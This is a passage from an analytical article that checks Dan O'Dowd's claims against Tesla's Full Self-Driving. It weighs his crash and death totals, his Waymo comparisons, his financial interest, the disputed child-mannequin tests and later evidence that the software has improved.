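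| Mid-2025 | 2,185 | 50 | Dawn Project, in the Santa Barbara Independent | Self-driving cars |
| 30 April 2026 | 3,069 | 59 | The Dawn Project | Self-driving technology |
| 2026 | 3,384 | 60 | Dawn Project, in TechFinitive | Accidents "caused by buggy code" |

O'Dowd gave Jacobsen no source, but the Dawn Project said its mid-2025 and April 2026 totals came from federal data, and his other figures fit the same series. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule covers both Autopilot and FSD. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) explains that nobody outside Tesla can separate the two, because NHTSA withholds the software version as confidential business information at Tesla's request. So O'Dowd had no basis for attributing all the crashes to FSD.

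The software did not necessarily cause every crash on NHTSA's list. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the censored reports to local news stories. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 miles an hour after what police called a possible medical episode. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a motorway lane, and the software may well have been at fault. Two other fatal crashes, one during a left turn and one at a stop sign, seem more likely to have involved FSD than Autopilot, which was not built for city junctions. None of the original news reports mentioned driver-assistance software, so the public would have struggled to learn of its role without the federal data.

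TechFinitive's interviewer raised a suspicion that Teslas switch off self-driving just before a crash. O'Dowd said this was "absolutely true" and that Tesla then blames the driver, who has about a second to react. He may be right that a second is too little, but NHTSA's 30-second rule covers such a crash even if self-driving has switched off.

Investigators have tied far fewer deaths to FSD. Of 65 deaths reported by October 2025, NHTSA's defect investigators had determined that two happened with FSD engaged, according to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature. A separate NHTSA investigation covers FSD's trouble with glare, dust and other things that obscure its cameras. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the agency had nine incidents that might be related, one of them fatal. That death could be one of the two in the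 testimony. The real number of deaths involving FSD is probably higher than two, because Tesla withholds so much information, but the public record doesn't show how much higher.

The totals also cannot show whether the software was becoming more dangerous. Between O'Dowd's 2025 and 2026 interviews, the crash total doubled and the death total rose by about a third, but more people were also using FSD on more roads. Electrek points out that the rate per mile could have been falling, and that Tesla publishes no mileage figures that outsiders can audit.

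### The Pinto and Takata comparisons

O'Dowd told Jacobsen that FSD had been involved in more fatal crashes than the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and had killed more people than Takata's airbags. The Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a tank that could leak or catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The airbags, made by the Japanese company Takata, could explode and spray metal into the car.

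According to the reference article *Ford Pinto*, NHTSA knew of 38 cases in which a rear impact made a Pinto's tank leak or burn, and 27 people died in them. The Associated Press' *US reports 28th death caused by exploding Takata air bag inflators* (2024) gives 28 deaths in the United States and at least 36 worldwide. O'Dowd's total of 44 is higher than any of these, but at least 28 of those deaths would have to involve FSD to exceed the Pinto's 27, and nobody has shown that. Investigators also linked the Pinto and Takata deaths to a physical defect, a burning tank or a burst inflator, while the Tesla total includes anyone who died in a crash with driver assistance on.

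In the interview, O'Dowd attributed all the deaths to FSD without mentioning Autopilot. His claim would have been easier to defend if he had made it about Tesla's driver-assistance software as a whole and said "involved in" throughout. He would then have had to explain why he called Autopilot "okay" in 2022, but he had good reason to change his mind, since Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023.

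### What he said about Waymo and Cruise

O'Dowd has used Waymo throughout as proof that self-driving cars can work. In 2022 he told Vice that its car "drives 30,000 miles without crashing". Vice's editors noted that the figure was already out of date. It also measured the distance between disengagements, when a test car stops driving itself or its human driver takes over, rather than between crashes. California's records show about 30,000 miles between disengagements in 2020 and about 8,000 in 2021.

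He gave Waymo's rivals the same credit: "Cruise has one. Pony.ai has one." California had already suspended Pony.ai's permit to test without a driver after a crash in October 2021. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. O'Dowd could not have foreseen the Cruise accident, but it shows that running without a driver does not prove a car is safe.

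By 2025 Waymo had far more experience, and O'Dowd cited its 4 million paid trips over the previous year. "No one has been hurt", he told Jacobsen. "No one has been killed." The first statement was false, because Waymo's 2023 study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles included crashes with injuries, though about 85% fewer per mile than human drivers have.

In 2026 he was more careful. He told TechFinitive that Waymo's cars "aren't perfect", but that independent analysis showed them cutting traffic accidents by 80%. Waymo has published a reduction of about that size, but the figure is for crashes that cause injuries and comes from the company's own analysis.

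Waymo's cars had meanwhile failed O'Dowd's favourite test, stopping for a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia did not stop properly for one, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In Austin, where O'Dowd had staged his own demonstration, the school district counted 19 violations and complained in a letter that NHTSA placed on file. One Waymo had driven past a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 and reported that violations had continued after the recall.

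If one failure that any driver would recognise were enough to ban a product, Waymo would have to be banned too. O'Dowd could reply that Waymo acknowledged the fault and recalled its software, while Tesla had left the problem alone for years. He could also point to Waymo's low injury rate, but then he would be defending Waymo with crash statistics while condemning Tesla with a staged test. Tesla's supporters could fairly ask him to judge both by the same measure.

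### "This team can never make it right"

O'Dowd became more critical of Tesla itself. In 2022 he mostly criticised its engineering. In 2025 he told Jacobsen that its conduct showed "the depths of greed and depravity". He also said he saw little difference between FSD and Theranos, the company that claimed to run 100 blood tests on a single drop of blood. A jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud in 2022.

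The comparison works best for Musk's promises. In October 2016 he said every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere. More than eight years later he admitted that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought FSD. In 2019 he promised a million robotaxis by 2020, and none appeared. Hetzner adds that Tesla's claim to lead the industry began with a 2016 video that Tesla had staged, as its top software engineer testified.

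The Theranos comparison works less well for the product. Theranos's customers couldn't tell that their blood tests were unreliable, while a Tesla owner can see FSD make mistakes and is told to watch it. Tesla's lawyers argue that missing a target is failure, not fraud. O'Dowd has shown that Musk was wrong year after year, but to prove fraud he would also need evidence that Musk knew it at the time.

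In early 2025 O'Dowd still spoke as though Tesla could repair FSD. He said the right thing would be to take it off the road and fix it, and he imagined that GM or Toyota would assign 100 engineers to the job. By 2026 he had given up on that, telling TechFinitive that "this team can never make it right" and that Tesla would probably need ten years if it fired them and started again. He cited failures that had lasted for years, and a cut-down version for older cars that he said hit barriers and crossed the yellow line. Those are reasons to doubt Tesla's schedule, but they don't prove that the team can never fix FSD. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, found in July 2026 that FSD was "genuinely improving", though it still needed a driver.

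O'Dowd's older worry about hackers and power grids does not come up in either interview. In 2026 he still objected to Tesla's methods, praising Waymo for using professional test drivers and criticising Tesla for leaving the testing to untrained customers. He never turned against self-driving cars in general, and he kept driving Teslas.

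## The objections put to him and how they hold up

### Does Green Hills profit from his campaign?

As soon as O'Dowd's first advertisement appeared, Tesla's supporters accused him of attacking a rival for money. Fox Business reported that Musk agreed with a tweet that said FSD's critics "always have a huge financial interest in a competing solution". Two days after the advertisement, CNBC's interviewer asked O'Dowd directly about the accusation. According to Tesla North, he first denied having such an interest, then said, "Sure, we're a competitor in a moderate way."

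Green Hills' customers include Toyota, Ford, Jaguar and Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems for many carmakers. O'Dowd has said that car software makes up about 40% of the company's business. On 5 January 2022, eleven days before the advertisement, Green Hills Software (2022) publicised its part in BMW's electric iX, which competes with Tesla's cars.

O'Dowd's defence to Vice, that Green Hills makes no self-driving software, is accurate but narrow. Green Hills Software's *Green Hills Platforms for Automotive* advertises a platform for every level of automated driving, up to cars that can drive themselves anywhere. In one design, a neural network works out how to drive, and a simpler program running on Green Hills' operating system checks whether the answer is plausible. If the two disagree, a third program, also running on that operating system, decides. Other companies supply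 the software that detects obstacles and plans the car's path.

O'Dowd stands to gain most from regulation. He wants rules for cars as strict as those for aircraft, and his company, Green Hills, already sells an operating system with the car industry's highest safety certification. Such rules would push carmakers towards products like his, even if Tesla never bought one. Brad Templeton, a consultant who once worked on Google's self-driving car, raised a related point in a post on his blog, 4brad, titled *Dan O'Dowd is the billionaire who says our cars & infrastructure are horribly vulnerable*. He wrote that the Dawn Project, which Vice had called a non-profit, is not one, will charge for services and may bring Green Hills business.

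In another reply, O'Dowd told Fox Business that competitors are the best source of information about a product because "they tear them apart". That is a fair reason to listen to him, but it assumes that he is a competitor, which he played down to Vice three months later. He also told Vice that the truly biased people were Tesla's shareholders. Some of his critics did own the stock. Teslarati's *Tesla's FSD Beta actually does stop for kids*, for example, disclosed that its writer was a shareholder. Their stake is a reason to check their claims too, but O'Dowd still has a stake of his own.

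People without O'Dowd's commercial interest made similar criticisms. When version 9 came out, months before O'Dowd's campaign, Consumer Reports objected to Tesla's use of owners as testers in *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*. Martin Eberhard, a co-founder of Tesla, told Fortune (2023) that the technology was "way too immature" for the road, though he may have held a grudge because Musk had forced him out of the company. O'Dowd also tolerated Autopilot in 2022, which fits poorly with a purely commercial motive because Autopilot competed more directly than FSD with the highway systems his customers sold.

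The objection about O'Dowd's business interest is strongest on disclosure. According to MediaPost's *Regional SB Ads Attack Tesla Self-Driving Software*, the 2023 Super Bowl advertisements did not appear to mention his business. If they didn't, viewers who were unaware of his interest could not take it into account when judging the advertisements.

O'Dowd's claim that the first Autopilot used Green Hills software, which Fox Business could not confirm, may have an indirect basis. Green Hills Software (2004) announced that Mobileye had used its programming tools to develop the first EyeQ, a chip that interprets camera images. CarExpert reports that ten years later Mobileye began supplying Tesla with hardware for the original Autopilot. If Mobileye was still using those tools, Green Hills contributed to Autopilot through a supplier. But O'Dowd said he "backed away from the project", which suggests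 that he dealt with Tesla directly, and the Mobileye connection doesn't support that.

### Why only Tesla?

Chris Clark of the software company Synopsys told the Guardian that someone could make a similar video about almost any company. His point applies to every film O'Dowd has released, because a series of failures can't show that one product is worse than another unless rival cars go through the same test. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) describes a comparison of this kind from early 2022, in which a Tesla Model Y hit a child-sized mannequin that another car detected. But Luminar, which makes the laser sensor the other car was using, organised the test.

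The Autopian's *That Anti-Tesla Full Self-Driving Super Bowl Ad Wasn’t Fair To Tesla* (2023) accepts most of what the advertisement showed but argues that O'Dowd chose the wrong target. General Motors, Ford and Nissan also sell Level 2 systems, and all of them require a person to watch a machine that does nearly all the work. The article argues that carmakers should reverse the roles, so that the human drives and the computer steps in when the human makes a mistake.

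O'Dowd answered in Vice that he "can't take on everybody at the same time", and he called self-driving cars "the most egregious" case of a wider problem. He also said that at least five or six companies had far better self-driving software. Templeton, who had seen other companies' cars, agreed that Tesla was well behind. He gave the software an F in 4brad's *I get and review Tesla FSD* and compared it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's drivers were then intervening about once every 13 miles, and he judged FSD worse.

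Carscoops noted in 2022 that drivers misunderstand every maker's driver-assistance system, but that no other maker's had been linked to as many accidents as Tesla's. But a system that customers use for more miles will have more crashes even if it is no more dangerous. O'Dowd had a better reason to single out Tesla in 2022, which was that it had given 100,000 customers unfinished software for city streets, while the rival products The Autopian named were mainly for highways. If the danger comes from drivers who stop paying attention, though, it extends to every Level 2 system, including Autopilot, which he exempted.

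### The driver is supposed to catch the errors

Tesla and its supporters say that the driver is responsible for correcting FSD's mistakes. *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests* (Askew, 2022) quoted Tesla's instruction to use the software only "if you will pay constant attention to the road". The Tesla owner behind the Whole Mars Blog account told Teslarati that FSD "is driver assistance and is not expected to be perfect". He said pedestrians faced no risk while the driver paid attention, "which the system ensures".

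Early mileage figures give weight to the objection that supervising drivers prevent most collisions. In August 2022 Musk told shareholders that customers had driven more than 40 million miles with FSD, as Hetzner (2022) reported in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*. At the Dawn Project's 2021 rate of likely collisions, an unsupervised car traveling at 30 miles an hour would hit something about every 18 miles, or about 2.2 million times over 40 million miles. Nothing close to that happened, so if the rate was even roughly right, drivers prevented nearly all of those collisions.

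Even if drivers supervising FSD catch nearly all of its mistakes, that may not be enough to make it as safe as ordinary driving. The Dawn Project's study put FSD's rate of likely collisions at about 26,500 times the human crash rate, so supervising drivers could fail to prevent only one in 26,500 of them to do as well as ordinary drivers. If the software were ten times better than the study suggested, they could still miss only one in 2,650.

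People struggle to stay attentive while supervising automated driving. The Autopian cites a 1948 study by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Driving is less monotonous than watching a clock, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many errors a Tesla owner will miss. But it suggests a problem that better software won't remove, because a driver who rarely needs to intervene has less reason to keep watching. NHTSA's later finding that Tesla drivers were not sufficiently engaged is consistent with this.

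O'Dowd's own reply, given to TechFinitive, was that Tesla's customers "didn't go to defensive driving school" and have one second to take over when the car is in trouble. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels 59 feet in that second. He also said the Dawn Project had published dozens of videos in which Tesla's driver monitoring fails, which answers the claim that the system ensures drivers pay attention.

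Training may matter less than O'Dowd thinks. Uber's car had a paid safety driver at the wheel when it killed the pedestrian. A late handover at least alerts the driver to a problem, but when FSD misreads a situation without detecting the error, the driver has to notice the mistake without any warning. This is a stronger argument than O'Dowd's, and it explains why the number of errors still matters when a human is supervising.

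### The child-mannequin tests of August 2022

On 9 August 2022 O'Dowd released the video that brought Tesla's legal threat. The Dawn Project had run the tests on 21 June at Willow Springs, a California racetrack, using a 2019 Model 3 with FSD Beta 10.12.2. The group published this account of the procedure and results:

1. The team marked out a lane 120 yards long with traffic cones and stood a child-sized mannequin in the middle of the far end.
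2. A professional driver, Art Haynie, brought the car up to 40 miles an hour and switched on FSD as he entered the lane.
3. He kept his hands off the wheel and his feet off the pedals for about 100 yards.
4. The car hit the mannequin in all three runs, at a reported 24, 27 and 25 miles an hour.

The next day Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases ‘test’* (2022) said that Haynie had never engaged FSD. In the advertisement, the line showing the car's planned path stayed grey and the Autopilot symbol was missing. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, thought that FSD might not work on a racetrack because it relied on map data, and that the car had simply slowed down by itself. The car's speeds don't show whether FSD was engaged, because slowing from 40 to 25 miles an hour over 100 yards takes only gentle braking, which could come from the software or from a Tesla's motor when nobody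 presses the accelerator.

The Dawn Project replied with a sworn statement in which Haynie said he believed FSD was on. The screenshot attached to it proved little, since Lambert recognised it as a warning from the settings menu. Then the group released more footage from inside the car. Lambert acknowledged in an update that it showed FSD working, and Stumpf and WhichCar read it the same way. So "never engaged" was wrong, though Electrek kept it in the headline. Lambert still had a good objection to the results. In the first run on the new footage, the car hit the mannequin at under 20 miles an hour, which matches none of the published speeds. He concluded that the group was manipulating its results. Careless record-keeping could also explain the mismatch, but either way the published results are unreliable.

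In a letter of 11 August, *Cease and Desist* (2022), Tesla's lawyers called O'Dowd's tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent". They demanded that he withdraw the videos, retract his claims within 24 hours and say whether competitors had paid for the tests. They also asked which regulators had endorsed his methods. O'Dowd refused to take the video down and called Musk, who describes himself as a free-speech absolutist, a "crybaby".

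Tesla's best evidence was that the 2022 Model 3 and Model Y had avoided child dummies in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group. Those tests covered automatic emergency braking, a separate feature from FSD, and used newer cars than O'Dowd's. On whether FSD was on, Tesla cited Electrek and offered no data from the car.

Other critics suspected that Haynie had pressed the accelerator, which the first video didn't show, and cited a blurry message on the car's screen as evidence. O'Dowd told CNN's Matt McFarland that the screen showed only messages about unavailable supercharging and uneven tyre wear. McFarland wrote in *People are now testing Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ on real kids* that CNN could not verify this because O'Dowd supplied no clearer footage. According to autoevolution, the only message in a later Dawn Project test concerned supercharging,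 which makes O'Dowd's explanation more believable but doesn't prove it for the earlier runs.

O'Dowd answered the other complaints with a second video. The team used a residential street without cones, so the car had room to steer around the mannequin. They also filmed the accelerator pedal. The car hit the mannequin again. In October The Dawn Project repeated the test on a public road in Goleta, California, with newer software and a mannequin that moved across the road. The driver showed the FSD display to the camera on each run. These later tests are stronger evidence than the racetrack video.

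Tesla owners ran their own tests, some with their children, until NHTSA publicly warned people not to. McFarland and Teslarati reported these results.

| Tester | Target | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmine Cupani | His son, aged 11 | 35 mph in a car park | Stopped well short |
| Tad Park | Two of his children | Started from rest | Stopped every time |
| Franklin Cadamuro | A "box boy" made of cardboard | Not given | Slowed, sped up and hit it |
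| Franklin Cadamuro | The same box boy | Higher speeds | Steered around it |
| Whole Mars Blog group | Mannequin | 40 mph | Slowed and moved over |

Cadamuro, a self-described "big Tesla Fan", suspected that the car lost track of the boxes once they were too close for its cameras to see. Raj Rajkumar, who researches self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that small children are harder for cameras to detect because they fill fewer pixels.

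The owners' tests disprove O'Dowd's claim that FSD will "indiscriminately mow down children", because the car often stopped. They don't show that FSD is safe, since even ten successful stops in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as one in four. On whether the car would hit a child, Stumpf answered "maybe", which he considered just as bad as yes.

Critics called the 2025 school-bus demonstration in Austin unfair as well. The Dawn Project reported that the car hit the mannequin without braking, but InsideEVs saw it brake to a full stop, too late to avoid the impact. Commenters said no human could have stopped in time either, but a human who had obeyed the bus's stop sign would not have been moving when the mannequin appeared.

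### Has FSD improved beyond his criticism?

In early 2026, the technology writer David Pogue argued in the Substack post *Dammit! Tesla’s Self-Driving Has Gotten Amazing* that lawsuits and investigations concern "old self-driving software that no longer exists". He said Tesla had replaced some 300,000 lines of hand-written code in 2024 with a system that learns from videos of human driving. His own car had since driven him through Manhattan on a rainy night and waited at a green light for a man Pogue thought he would have hit if he had been driving. He also described an owner who had crossed the country without once taking over.

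O'Dowd disagreed in TechFinitive, where he called the new version "just pathetic". He said the Dawn Project had given FSD a California driving test, which it "failed completely four times." He did not say which version or car the group tested. That matters because he complained in the same answers about a reduced version for older Teslas, which may drive much worse than the software Pogue praised.

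A drive across the country without an intervention is strong evidence that FSD has improved, since AMCI's testers had to intervene about once every 13 miles in 2024, but it is weak evidence that FSD is safe. If nothing goes wrong over a given distance, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below three failures in that distance. For a trip of 3,000 miles, that means fewer than one intervention per 1,000 miles, if the trip was typical. To show by the same method that FSD crashes no more often than human drivers, it would have to drive about 1.45 million miles without a crash or human help. That is three times the average distance people drive between police-reported crashes.

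Tesla has the mileage to attempt such a comparison, but its executives have given different figures. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, the finance chief called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, while Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". A reduction of 85% would make it less than seven times safer. Musk's figure came from a revised Tesla method, according to the letter. All such figures describe FSD with a driver correcting it, so they can't show how the software would do alone, which was the subject of O'Dowd's original count.

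Tesla's robotaxis are a closer test of that. Tesla's willingness to carry passengers in them is a sign of progress, but The Dawn Project calculated from Tesla's incident data that those in Austin crash about four times as often as the average human driver, even with safety monitors on board. Comparing them only with police-reported human crashes gives a higher figure. In early 2026 the robotaxis crashed about once every 57,000 miles, more than eight times the human rate for police-reported crashes. A factor of four implies a human baseline that also includes some of the minor bumps police never record. The fleet was small, and the rate may have changed since.

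Serious failures also continued in new cars. On 25 March 2026 a Model Y turned left into the path of a pickup truck in Batavia, Illinois, and the crash killed a passenger in the Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, found that Tesla told NHTSA its driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". His headline names FSD and the federal report doesn't, but a left turn at a junction makes FSD much more likely than Autopilot. The car was a 2026 model, so it is hard to blame software from years earlier. Tesla withheld the version number, so outsiders can't tell whether it was one that reviewers had praised. NHTSA's investigation into how FSD handles glare and dust also covers recent cars.

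Pogue conceded that FSD "is not there yet" and still makes "the occasional baffling move". He uses it for almost every drive and has noticed that he is forgetting how to drive. O'Dowd's description of FSD as the worst driver on the road looks out of date for the newest cars. His objection to leaving ordinary owners in charge of it still seems valid, because as the software improves, they get less practice for when it fails.

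### What interviewers pressed and what they let pass

CNBC's interviewer pressed O'Dowd hardest on his financial interest, in January 2022, and got an admission from him. The interviewer also asked whether 22 videos were enough to judge FSD, and O'Dowd replied, "We're doing more." Vice raised the conflict of interest again that April but moved on when he called the charge "a sham". It also asked why he concentrated on Tesla and whether he opposed self-driving cars in general. That August, McFarland tried to find out what was on the test car's screen and reported that he couldn't.

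In 2025 and 2026 the questions were easier. Jacobsen did not challenge most of O'Dowd's claims. Thomson, in TechFinitive, described Green Hills' customers as the US military and "commercial clients", without mentioning carmakers, and did not ask about money. He did ask whether the campaign was "an anti-Tesla/Musk thing", and O'Dowd pointed to his family's Teslas. When Thomson asked whether Tesla could fix FSD, he did not mention the favourable reviews or Tesla's safety figures.

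Neither Vice nor TechFinitive asked O'Dowd why an error that the driver corrects should count against the software, though this objection is central to Tesla's defence. Interviewers also questioned him less closely when his accusations were more serious. In January 2022 he had to defend a count of mistakes in online videos. Four years later he cited 60 deaths, and no one asked how many involved FSD.
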